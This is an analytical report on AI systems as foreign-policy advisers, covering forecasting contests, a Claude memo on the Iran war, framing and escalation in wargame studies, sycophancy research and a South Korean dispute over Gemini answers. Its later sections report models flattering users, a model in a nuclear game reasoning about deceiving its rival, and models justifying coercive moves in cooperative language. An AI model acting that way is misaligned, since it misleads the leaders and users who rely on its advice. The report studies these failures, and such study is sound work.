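The first outright AI victory came on 5 September 2026, in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots. Hundreds of entrants predicted such things as the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Forecasts earned more points the closer they were to the truth and the longer they stayed close. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems took first,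 second and fifth place, and people third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

The Cup is weaker evidence than the contest with the Pros, because anyone can enter and the best human forecasters may not have entered. It also covers only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people are still better at forecasting years ahead, though capable AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this properly.

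Most of the top entries were also specialised systems, and a leader who opens a chatbot isn't using one of them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. But governments can hire the companies that build specialised systems, and Mantic has already worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

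Few leaders have superforecasters on their staff, so the tournaments set a higher standard than an AI adviser has to meet. The NATO officials in Jeffrey Friedman's survey did worse on average than someone would have done by answering 50% to every question. Their scores are not directly comparable with ForecastBench's because the questions differed, and nobody in these contests had secret intelligence. Still, an AI system that roughly matches superforecasters would probably beat most officials on questions that public information can answer. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from the AI company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

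### Why a good forecast is not yet good advice

Suppose an AI system correctly tells a leader that there is a 20% chance of a neighbour attacking within three months. To decide whether to reinforce the border, the leader also needs to know how reinforcing it would change that chance. Reinforcement might deter the neighbour and cut the chance to 10%, or it might look like preparation for an attack and raise the chance to 30%.

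Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional forecasts, which answer questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?", and found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The institute's experts believed that AI had improved since then but still trailed the best superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test.

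Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Governments often impose sanctions when war already looks likely, so wars may be more common after sanctions than after quiet periods. A system that has learned this pattern could correctly forecast a higher chance of war if sanctions are imposed, even if sanctions don't cause war. To advise a leader on whether to impose sanctions, the system has to estimate how the sanctions themselves would change the chance of war.

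Such estimates are hard to check because nobody can rerun history with a different decision. The institute's researchers are trying to get round this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build and run civilisations. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. As a first step, this will show whether AI systems can tell cause from coincidence in a game.

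An adviser must also act on its own forecasts. In July 2026 Stair AI (2026), which sells tools for auditing AI systems, reported on 56 AI agents that had bet on football's World Cup. About 68% would have ended with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own stated probabilities. In 24% of bets, the agents went against the outcome their own reasoning most supported. Those bets were not necessarily mistakes, since backing an unlikely winner can be sensible when the odds are generous. The bet-sizing result is harder to excuse, though it comes from a company's press release about its own product.

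Finally, a forecast does not determine what the leader should want. Pozniak and Sania note that governments pursue security, legitimacy, economic advantage and their own political survival all at once. Two advisers who agree on every probability can still recommend opposite policies if one cares more about avoiding casualties and the other about keeping an ally. When an AI system gives a single recommendation, it also depends on some ranking of these goals, which the leader may not know.

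### Claude and the Iran war

Alex de Waal, a professor at Tufts University, asked Claude to write the memo that a national security adviser might have given President Donald Trump before the United States joined Israel's attack on Iran in 2026. He describes the exercise in the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* He asked for about 2,000 words on the possible outcomes and risks, including how Iran would retaliate. He told Claude to assume the attack would begin with the killing of Iran's supreme leader, and to use only public material dated 26 February 2026 or earlier.

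The memo took about four minutes. It gave a rapid collapse of the Iranian government a 10–15% chance, a prolonged regional war 40–50%, a stalemate that strengthened Iran's hardliners 35–45%, and a deal with factions of Iran's Revolutionary Guards almost no chance. It predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting for the military situation to become clear. The strait did close, and AI companies were later forecasting when it would reopen. The memo also warned that Israel and the United States would differ over targets and how the war should end, and advised the president to consider alternatives such as sanctions and covert sabotage.

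This is an impressive demonstration of what an AI can do with public information in four minutes. Any president could have had a clear written warning about Hormuz at almost no cost.

The test is much weaker evidence of whether Claude would have been right beforehand, because de Waal ran it after the war had begun. He checked that every source was dated 26 February or earlier, but hindsight could still have helped, since a web search carried out after an event may rank old articles that turned out to be right above ones that turned out to be wrong. The prompt also included a description of how the attack would start and a specific question about retaliation, which pointed Claude towards the danger. Iran had threatened to close the strait many times before, so a competent human adviser might well have given the same warning. De Waal doesn't know what Trump's advisers told him.

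One case also can't show whether the probabilities were good. If a prolonged war follows, a forecast of 45% looks reasonable, but so would 30% or 80%. Checking them would take dozens of such memos, sealed before the decisions, to see whether events given a 45% chance happened about 45% of the time. Some memos would have to cover attacks that leaders considered and then called off, because a system that always predicts disaster will appear accurate whenever disaster follows.

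The memo also gave probabilities for what would follow an attack but none for what would follow the alternatives, and a president needs both to compare the options. De Waal had not asked for the missing probabilities, and a leader in a hurry might not ask either.

### Does the same question get the same advice?

The third premise was that an AI applies one standard. Its advice doesn't vary with fatigue or mood, but it can still vary on the same facts when someone repeats the question, rewords it, asks it in another language or uses a different model.

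In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth repeatedly asked five language models what to do in an invented military crisis, let them answer in their own words, and scored how far the answers differed in meaning. Each model's answers differed in substance, and some pairs of recommendations had little or nothing in common. The answers were still inconsistent when the researchers removed the names of the countries.

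The researchers then turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words and reworded the prompts without changing their meaning. For most of the models, the rewording could change the advice more than randomness had. An official who turns off the randomness, which is an obvious fix for inconsistent advice, will get much the same answer to an identical question asked ten times and may take it for a settled judgement. A colleague who phrases the question differently could get different advice.

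Those models are now obsolete, so the measurements of how much their answers varied are out of date. More recent evidence suggests that the problem is smaller but has not disappeared. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own, which usually forecast five times with the same prompt and submitted a combination of the five. Builders would have no reason to do this if one run were enough. AlgorithmWatch's 2026 tests with different senders and sources show that irrelevant background can still change an answer.

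A model is trained on different texts about a border dispute in each language, and texts in one side's language will tend to favour that side. A leader who asks in Arabic and an official who asks in English may therefore get different accounts from the same system. Slunkin adds that machine translation still needs closer supervision in rarer languages. Leaders of small countries may thus get worse advice from the same product than leaders who work in English.

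The effect of changing the model or its settings is easier to measure. Metaculus gave its bots the same prompt and changed little except the model. The bot running GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points per question, while one running the newer GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6. The difference could be chance, but it suggests that a newer version isn't always a better adviser. Setting GPT-5.1 to reason for less time before answering cut its score to 4.6. Metaculus tried eight such pairs, and the version that reasoned for longer scored higher every time. An official may not know that this setting exists, and a department could lower it to save money.

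Suppliers also update their models often, and governments change suppliers, as Britain did when it wound down Redbox. Pozniak and Sania argue that governments should therefore keep retesting rather than rely on a single good result. A leader who has spent a year learning when to trust an AI adviser may have to relearn this after an update.

Human advisers are inconsistent too, as Friedman's paired questions about Boko Haram and ISIS showed, but an AI's inconsistency is easier to detect. An aide can put the same question to a model in ten separate conversations, worded differently each time, and see within minutes whether the advice changes. An ambassador asked the same question ten times would remember the first answer, so the later ones wouldn't be independent.

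### When more advisers help

If an AI's answers to the same question vary, the leader can average them. This reduces random error but not any bias the answers share.

Suppose a leader wants to know how many days a neighbour's force at the border could fight before it needed new supplies. An adviser's bias is the average error over many answers, so one who says 65 days on average when the truth is 60 has a bias of 5. The variance is the average squared distance between the adviser's answers and their own average. Any single error is the bias plus a random deviation. Squaring that sum and averaging over many answers makes the cross term disappear, because the deviations average zero. This leaves

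mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The square root of the mean squared error gives a typical error in days.

Now suppose the leader averages the estimates of n advisers. Each has a variance of s², and r is the correlation between any two advisers' errors. If r is 0, one adviser's mistake tells you nothing about another's, and if r is 1 they all make the same mistake. The variance of their average is

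s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero but the first stays at s²r. Consulting more people therefore averages out their individual errors but not the errors they share.

If five officials have no bias, with s = 10 days for each and r = 0.2, the variance of their average is 100 × (0.2 + 0.8/5) = 36. The average would therefore typically be wrong by 6 days, compared with 10 days for one official alone.

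An AI adviser in this invented case is much steadier, with s = 4, but has a bias of 5 days. The mean squared error of a single answer is 25 + 16 = 41, so the typical error is 6.4 days, slightly worse than the staff's. Averaging five independent runs cuts the variance to 3.2 and the typical error to 5.3 days, which is better than the staff's. Averaging a hundred runs still leaves an error just over 5 days, and more runs can't bring it below 5. A hundred answers close to 65 days would look very convincing to the leader, even though the correct answer is 60.

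The result depends on the numbers: with a bias of 8, the AI would do worse than the staff however many times anyone ran it. A leader can easily see variation between runs, but bias shows up only when someone knows the right answer. That is seldom the case in foreign policy, unlike in forecasting tournaments, which provide hundreds of right answers.

Using both works best in this example. If the staff's average and the AI's five-run average have unrelated random errors, the midpoint between them has a bias of 2.5 days and a typical error of about 4 days, which is better than either alone. The formula assumes that the advisers are about equally good, and including many poor ones can make the average worse. Wilson reports that in the Metaculus contest, the ten best bots almost matched the Pros, but a team of all 274 bots lost to the Pros by 12 points per question.

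Combining people and AI also works only if the people form their own views first. Suppose the five officials all consult the same AI before they answer, and the correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If each official is as accurate as before, the variance of their average becomes 100 × (0.8 + 0.2/5) = 84. Their typical error rises from 6 days to about 9.2, almost as large as that of one official working alone. Yet because the five would agree more closely, the leader might well feel surer of the answer.

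The AI would probably make each official more accurate too, which would offset some of the damage. To bring the group's error back down to 6 days, each official's own typical error would have to fall from 10 days to about 6.5, and the AI would have to pass on none of its bias. That may be possible on questions where AI forecasts well. But on a question that depends on secret or planted information, everyone could make the same mistake.

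Pozniak and Sania see the same danger on a larger scale, since ministries and allied governments often buy from the same few suppliers. If two allies separately conclude that a neighbour is bluffing, each would normally take the other's view as confirmation, but that confirmation is much weaker if both got the idea from the same model.

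## Would an AI adviser be dispassionate?

Calling an adviser dispassionate can mean that the adviser feels no emotion, has no personal stake in the decision, or gives the same advice however the facts are worded. In a border crisis, fear may lead an aide to urge retreat, a general may favour an attack that would raise his standing, and a minister may back a plan because a memo called it a chance to recover lost land. An adviser could avoid any one of these failings and still have the others.

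Elbaum and Panter (2025) write in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that language models can generate ideas "without human bias or emotion". These are two separate claims, and the one about emotion is safer because nobody has shown that today's models feel anything. A model also has no job to lose, so a leader cannot punish it for bad news as Lyndon Johnson punished Hubert Humphrey. However, the company that supplies the model has interests that can shape its training.

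A model that feels nothing can still respond to emotive wording, because it learned from text written by people who have feelings. Suppose that in human writing, mobilisation follows descriptions of a threatened homeland more often than descriptions of a promising opportunity. A model that has learned this pattern will give mobilisation a higher probability when the prompt describes a threat than when it describes an opportunity.

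### The same border, described as a loss or a gain

People tend to take bigger risks when they are losing. This hawkish bias is part of prospect theory, developed by Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested whether five language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do the same.

In one of his scenarios, a neighbour has moved forces into a disputed border region, and the model plays the leader who must respond. Negotiating secures 0.5 points of territory for certain, deploying matching forces gives a 50% chance of 1 point, and a full offensive gives a 25% chance of 2 points. All three options therefore have the same expected value of 0.5 points. In one version of the prompt, the country faces the permanent loss of land that rightfully belongs to it, and in the other, it has an opportunity to strengthen its position.

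With the opportunity wording, the models negotiated 67.5% of the time. With the loss wording, they negotiated only 25.2% of the time and otherwise sent matching forces. This is a framing effect, in which people or models choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. An official drafting the prompt could change the recommendation from talking to deploying troops without altering the odds. In a similar naval crisis, the loss wording reduced the share of decisions to negotiate from 54.6% to 24.2%. In a trade dispute, the wording made little difference, and the models negotiated slightly more often when they faced a loss.

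Across the three English-language dispute scenarios, the models chose the most extreme option only once in more than 700 valid decisions. In a sports scenario with the same odds, they chose the riskiest play 85.6% of the time when their team was losing. Payne concludes that the language of crisis and diplomacy leads models to act as responsible statesmen and avoid extreme gambles. Framing still affected their choices in the disputes, since the loss wording moved them from talks to a military deployment.

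A simpler explanation for part of the contrast with sport is that a military offensive kills people and may widen the war, and the points do not include those harms. In one answer, OpenAI's o3 calculated that all three options had the same expected value, then rejected the offensive because of probable casualties and the risk of a wider conflict. A sensible human adviser would do the same. The two sports prompts also described different situations. The team was tied in one and 15 points behind with two minutes left in the other, and a coach who is far behind has good reason to gamble. The border dispute is better evidence of framing, although the words "rightfully belong" add a moral claim that the opportunity version lacks.

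Payne also ran the border dispute in French. The models still rarely chose the full offensive (12 of 245 decisions). But with the opportunity wording, they chose one of the two military options 60% of the time, compared with 32.5% in English. A bilingual government could therefore get bolder advice by asking the same question in its other language.

Asking the model to do the arithmetic does not remove framing effects. In the military scenarios, o3 calculated the expected values correctly about 85% of the time, but the loss wording still made it more likely to take risks in the border and naval crises. The models that reasoned at length before answering were no less susceptible as a group. Framing effects did disappear when Payne removed the story and gave GPT-4o and o3 the choice in mathematical symbols. Both models then nearly always answered that the options were equal, and when he required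 them to choose, they took the certain one every time. However, o3 assumed in its working that value was proportional to points, which makes equality the only correct answer. The test shows that the models can recognise equivalent gambles, but a leader would have to decide what everything in a border crisis is worth before putting it into symbols.

### Threats in the Greenland simulation

Payne's models are now well over a year old. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) used eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2, to simulate the dispute over American attempts to acquire Greenland. The models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada over five rounds. In each round, every player chose one of eight actions, four of which counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements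 and threats to leave an alliance.

The share of escalatory moves rose from 10.7% with a neutral description to 28.6% when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. All eight models escalated more, but by very different amounts. On the index Adl and Williams use, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 0.061 to 0.077 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 from 0.065 to 0.248.

This is weaker evidence about dispassion than the border result, though it looks like the same effect on a larger scale. If Denmark learns that a powerful ally may try to take Greenland, it has good reason to strengthen its defences, so even a perfectly dispassionate adviser would change its advice. The overall rate also includes Danish resistance to American pressure. A cleaner test would describe the same threat once in calm words and once in alarming ones.

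When Adl and Williams also tried prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, 10.9% of moves were escalatory. That is almost the same rate as with the neutral description, so the legal wording may have had no effect, though they read the result as evidence that legal language can offset coercive framing. Testing whether legal language reduces escalation when a prompt contains a threat would require comparing prompts containing the threat with and without that language.

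The data also have a serious flaw. Adl and Williams classed 1,160 of their 3,615 games as mock runs, in which stand-in software generated the moves. Every confirmed real game was in English, so they base their main results on the English games, but 317 of those 2,572 were also mock runs. Those mock runs are too few to explain such a large effect unless most of them fell under one type of prompt, but they make the exact percentages unreliable.

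### What the crisis simulations found

Researchers have also used wargames, structured simulations of an invented crisis, to see how far models escalate. A 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues caused much of the early alarm. As Elbaum and Panter describe it, five models each ran a world of eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. Those models are long obsolete, but later researchers have reused the study's design.

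Elbaum and Panter reran the experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B, to see whether ordinary users could reduce the escalation. They scored actions from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for a nuclear attack. The average score was 6.37 with the original settings. Turning the temperature, which controls randomness, down almost to zero cut the average by 48%, to 3.33. Asking the model instead to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57%, to 2.76. A prompt about balancing aims and risks cut it by 28%, and a short summary of research on escalation cut it by 8%.

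Officials can make both changes without technical training, which is encouraging. The results are less encouraging about whether an AI adviser would be dispassionate. The temperature setting has nothing to do with the crisis, yet it changed how aggressively the model acted. If fewer than fifty words can make a model much calmer, a different fifty might make it more aggressive. The results come from ten runs per setting on one weak model, which Elbaum and Panter chose as a hard test. They note that escalation is sometimes the right choice, and their scores do not measure whether the countries achieved their aims.

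Two Stanford exercises using Taiwan Strait scenarios left very different impressions of OpenAI's models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three of the models with national security experts who had to advise the American president during a confrontation with Chinese militia boats. The abstract published in October 2024 gives 107 experts. A fuller version gives 214, in 48 teams, and mentions background data from the first 107, so the 214 evidently include the original 107.

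The models and the experts often agreed. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while the number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models showed more restraint than the experts by more often recommending holding fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let a new AI weapon do the targeting, which leaned towards escalation. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which put American lives first and avoiding escalation last, GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often.

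The researchers had each model write out a discussion among the advisers before it chose, and longer discussions led to more aggressive choices although the crisis had not changed. Describing every adviser on a team as a strict pacifist, or every one as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the choices, though it should have mattered a great deal. The invented advisers also rarely disagreed, even when the prompt required a debate.

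*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) reports almost the reverse from an exercise at George Mason University. A human committee and a committee simulated by GPT-4 faced the same crisis, and a human team playing China responded to each separately. The human committee threatened force, launched cyber operations and escorted ships through a blockade, while GPT-4 favoured high-level talks and defensive measures. The China team backed down against the human committee, but against GPT-4 it attacked the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion.

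If that result were typical, a calm adviser could be dangerous, because an opponent may mistake restraint for weakness. But it came from a single game, in which Americans played China and heard some of the human committee's discussions, so they may have understood the committee's resolve better than a real adversary would. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge both problems.

It is still unclear whether more recent models would be dispassionate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. All-out nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely. When threatened, the models escalated more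 often than they complied.

Deadlines greatly changed the models' behaviour. Claude won all its games against the other models without a time limit and a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a limit and 75% with one, because it was passive in open-ended games but became willing to use nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. Some change is reasonable, since a deadline is relevant to a decision, but a leader who had seen GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would have badly misjudged it. Each model played only twelve games against the other two.

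*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students in four simulations, three about international disputes and one about an American wildfire. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, and both the students and all six models chose more severe actions than before. The study's design may explain part of the fall in agreement, because the students discussed the first round's results before choosing again, while each model had to decide both rounds for every country in one answer.

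The models kept explaining their actions in cooperative terms even as those actions became harsher. Roughly a third of the explanations appealed mainly to stability and de-escalation. Adl and Williams describe a similar pattern in one Greenland game, where Mistral Large 3 chose coercive actions and justified them in the language of law and institutions. A leader who judges an AI adviser by its measured tone could therefore miss how forceful its recommendation is.

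| Study | Models | Design | Number of games | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Five, from 2023 or earlier | Eight countries, 14 days, 27 actions | Ten runs of each simulation | All showed initial escalation |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | Advice to a president, two moves, 21 actions | 80 per configuration; 48 human teams | Broad agreement with experts, but some more aggressive choices |
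| Jaffer and Jones | GPT-4 | Committee's own recommendations, human opponent | One | AI more diplomatic than people |
| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral-7B | Rivera's design, neutral start | Ten per setting | Simple changes roughly halved escalation |
| Payne, nuclear crises | Three | Two rival leaders, 30 options | 21 | No accommodation or withdrawal |
| Solopova and colleagues | Six | Fixed menus, up to two rounds | Four simulations | Harsher second round, cooperative explanations |
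| Adl and Williams | Eight | Six players, five rounds, eight actions | 3,615, including 1,160 mock runs | More escalation under coercive framing |

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models. The most aggressive model in Rivera's study was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual final training, in which developers reward the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Finished products also differ. In the English Greenland games, 8.4% of Claude Opus 4.7's moves were escalatory, compared with 31.7% of Kimi K2.6's. A finding about how "AI" behaves in a crisis may therefore not hold for every supplier's product.

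The same model could also give more hawkish advice to one country than to another. Elbaum and Panter report that Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on hundreds of foreign policy scenarios and found them most aggressive when playing the United States or the United Kingdom.

The results also depend on which actions a model can choose. In Payne's border dispute, the only alternatives to negotiating away half the territory were military, so a model could not choose to wait or go to an international court, even if it would have preferred to. Lamparth and colleagues let teams pick many actions at once and measured aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of calming ones. That score depends partly on how many of each the designers listed. At George Mason, GPT-4 could write its own recommendations, and it proposed evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and legal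 action, which a short list might have left out.

The length of a game can make one tendency look harmless or alarming. Suppose a model picks the most extreme option once in 700 decisions, roughly the rate in Payne's English-language disputes. In a test with one decision per game, it will seem almost perfectly safe. In Rivera's design, eight countries act on each of 14 days, which gives at least 112 decisions. The chance that at least one of them is extreme is

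1 − (699/700)¹¹² ≈ 0.15.

The same model would therefore take the extreme option in about one in seven long games. If it took that option in one of every hundred decisions, the figure would be about two in three. The calculation treats the decisions as independent, which is generous because in a real game one attack makes another more likely.

Finally, the games had different opponents. In the game that Lamparth and colleagues used, China's behaviour in the second move did not depend on what the players had done in the first, so neither caution nor aggression could bring an advantage. In the George Mason game the opponent did react, and GPT-4 seems to have lost because it was cautious.

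### Playing a leader and advising one

In most of these studies the model played a state. It received a country's aims and history and chose an action, which then took effect. An adviser's output instead goes to a person, who can question it, compare it with other advice or reject it. The rate at which a model launches missiles in a game is therefore a poor estimate of how often a leader advised by that model would launch them.

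A model playing a leader may also produce what such a leader would plausibly do, which can differ from what the model would recommend. The results for American and British roles fit that explanation, but those for pacifists and sociopaths do not, because a plausible portrayal would have made them behave differently.

The games are more informative about which responses a model treats as normal and which details change them. If the words "permanent loss" make a model playing a leader send troops, they may also make a model writing a brief put the military option first. The effect may not be equally large in both cases, but it would be surprising if it were absent from the brief.

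The two Taiwan exercises come closest to real advice, because the players were making recommendations to a president. Although GPT-4 lost the George Mason game, the human committee said afterwards that they would probably have considered many of its suggestions, and often adopted them, if their staff or an AI assistant had raised them. GPT-4 also failed to answer some specific questions, and the organisers chose not to ask them again, as a leader's aide could. Elbaum and Panter recommend that future simulations bring in human decision-makers at critical moments, which would show how much of a model's aggression remains after a sceptical person has reviewed its advice.

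### Would fear, empathy and hesitation help?

Even if an AI adviser ignored irrelevant wording, some people would still object to its lack of feeling, because they believe emotion makes leaders act more safely in a crisis. Elbaum and Panter note that leaders often need to put themselves in an opponent's place, understand the harm war does beyond material losses, and slow events down until people calm down.

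Fear can help an adviser take a plan's dangers seriously. Someone who is afraid of nuclear war will hesitate over a plan with a 2% chance of starting one, even if the plan is otherwise good. Human advisers usually have a personal stake too, since they and their families may live in the city that the enemy would strike. Having nothing to lose makes it easier for an adviser to deliver bad news, but it also removes this reason for caution. Lamparth and colleagues mention that when the American military tried replacing human wargame players with computer models, play became more "rational" and nuclear use increased. The assumed explanation was that computers lacked moral values and empathy. But those early systems had little in common with language models, which learn from a great deal of writing about the horror of nuclear war.

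Empathy helps a leader find a settlement that the other side can accept, as Llewellyn Thompson's did in the Cuban missile crisis. Hesitation gives people time to discover that a report is false. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm. He later spoke of a gut feeling, but he had also reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

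The usual reply to this objection is that an adviser can describe emotions without having them. Thompson's insight was about what Khrushchev needed, and Petrov's argument was about how a real attack would look. A system that feels nothing could state either. In the nuclear games, Payne found that models reasoned in detail about what their rivals believed and how they might react. The Mistral experiment offers some further support, since asking the model for thoughts about de-escalation was enough to make it act with more restraint.

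Understanding an opponent does not by itself make anyone gentler. In one of Payne's games, a model reasoned that its rival "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". It was using accurate empathy to deceive. A system could likewise write a moving paragraph about a war's likely victims and then recommend starting the war.

Human emotion is not a dependable restraint either. Leaders who fear a first strike may strike first, and anger and pride have prolonged many wars. At George Mason, only the committee that could feel fear kept raising the stakes. We also can't tell whether the absence of fear explains the lack of withdrawals in Payne's nuclear games unless people play the same games.

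The disagreement is about what emotion contributes to a decision. An AI adviser can supply in writing much of the information that emotion provides, such as what an opponent cannot bear to lose. But if emotion matters mainly as a motive for restraint, somebody involved in the decision has to feel it. The leader still can, if he or she has time to think and knows what the recommended action would do to people. The objection to an unemotional adviser is therefore strongest when a leader approves an AI's recommendation within minutes, or sees only a short list of options from which the system has already dropped waiting.

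## Would an AI adviser tell a leader unwelcome things, and whose interests would it serve?

Language models often tell users what they seem to want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. An AI adviser might therefore fail to point out the faults of a leader's favoured plan, even though, unlike an official, it has no job to lose. Its answers can also favour someone other than the leader, because of the texts it learned from, the interests of the organisation that built it, or deliberate tampering.

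### How approval produces agreement

Sycophancy probably comes largely from the way developers finish training a chatbot. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, a second system that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to give answers that score highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model gives those answers higher scores.

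This training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose two answers are equally good, except that one agrees with the user, and people pick that one 60% of the time, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. In the standard mathematical account, training multiplies the chatbot's original odds of agreeing by 1.5ᵏ, where k is larger when developers push harder for high scores. A chatbot that agreed half the time before training started with odds of 1. If k is 1, it ends up agreeing 60% of the time, the same rate at which people picked the agreeing answer. If k is 5, its odds rise to about 7.6, and it agrees 88% of the time.

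The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some kinds of sycophancy have grown after such training, but that most of the evidence is observational. Researchers often can't tell whether the reward model, the method of adjusting the chatbot or the two together were responsible.

### How often models side with the user

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. It also reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic answers left people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

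Participants also rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The study concerned private quarrels, and a leader with a professional staff may respond differently. But the result suggests that a leader's satisfaction with an AI adviser is poor evidence that its advice is good.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is more reassuring about the consequences. Every model in its comparison gave more reasons for the user's position than against it, but even chatbots that the researchers had made especially sycophantic did not polarise participants' choices. The two findings are compatible because people can become surer of a choice without changing it. But a leader who becomes surer may stop looking for alternatives.

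Newer models are not clearly less sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy. The average rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, a small increase but too large to be chance, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0.

Four recent models did much better in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), with sycophancy rates at or near 0% on older tests, which include questions that rest on a false premise. The paper interprets these results as a sign that the tests have become too easy. Current models may have learned to reject plain factual errors while still taking the user's side on matters of judgement, which make up most of a leader's questions.

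*FIGS* (2026) used a harder test, in which eight current models held longer conversations with simulated users. Failure rates for sycophancy ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight models failed about half the time or more. When the researchers told the models to put accuracy first, Gemini's rate fell to 7.4%, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 27.4% to 3.1%.

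The instruction also made the models colder. Gemini failed the study's test for coldness 5.5% of the time without the instruction and 41.8% with it. The instruction is probably still worth using for advice on a border crisis, but a leader who dislikes the colder tone can have the instruction removed or stop consulting the model.

### A courtier without a career

Officials, like courtiers before them, have a career motive to agree with a leader who can promote or dismiss them. An AI model has no career to protect, but if customers prefer flattering answers, the company that supplies it has a commercial reason to let it flatter them.

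Unlike human advisers who flatter only the powerful, a model will agree with almost anyone, so a leader's rivals can get the same encouragement from the same product. An aide can check a model for flattery by hiding what the leader wants to hear, describing the leader's plan as an opponent's proposal and seeing whether the assessment gets worse. That test wouldn't work on an official who has sat through the leader's meetings and already knows what the leader wants.

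### The president who asked Gemini

In October 2026 South Korea's president and his opponents consulted the same chatbot, and each side published an answer that supported its own case.

The dispute began with an overhaul of the criminal justice system that took away prosecutors' power to start their own investigations. As part of it, the government launched the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency on 2 October. President Lee Jae-myung wanted the agency's chief and the head of the new Prosecution Service to attend Cabinet meetings, although the heads of investigative bodies had customarily stayed away. Critics objected that these agencies might have to investigate the president or his ministers. The subject was especially sensitive because Lee's trials on corruption allegations have been on hold since he took office.

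The agency's chief, Kim Ji-yong, attended on 20 October. The next day Lee published a post on X headed "I asked Gemini", reproduced in United Daily News' *李在明稱「我問過Gemini」作施政答辯 反對派：乾脆讓AI做總統* (2026). The post cites the constitution and the Government Organization Act, which puts both agencies under the president's supervision. It calls the case against attendance "unconstitutional" sophistry and says that excluding the two chiefs would put investigators beyond democratic control. It does not include Lee's question.

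Na Kyung-won, a lawmaker from the opposition People Power Party, answered with her own Gemini response, a warning that using the president's general supervisory power to justify attendance could threaten the agencies' political neutrality. Na accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question", according to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026).

Na declared that attendance itself was grounds for impeachment, but that claim was not in her Gemini answer. According to OhmyNews' *이재명 AI 답변에 보수야권 "대통령을 제미나이로 바꾸자"*, the answer included the claim that if a president used supervision to put pressure on particular investigations, that could be an abuse of power or grounds for impeachment.

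Another member of her party, Kim Jae-won, presented his own exchange with Gemini at a party meeting on 22 October. According to OhmyNews, the answers changed as he added premises. He first asked whether attendance wasn't likely to damage public trust in investigations. Gemini's answer was that the law appeared to allow it, but that it could create an impression of compromised independence. Kim then added that the president was himself a defendant. The next, harsher answer was that applying ordinary administrative principles to such a case invited strong suspicion. But when he asked whether Gemini should replace the president, the answer was no, because elected officials must make such decisions.

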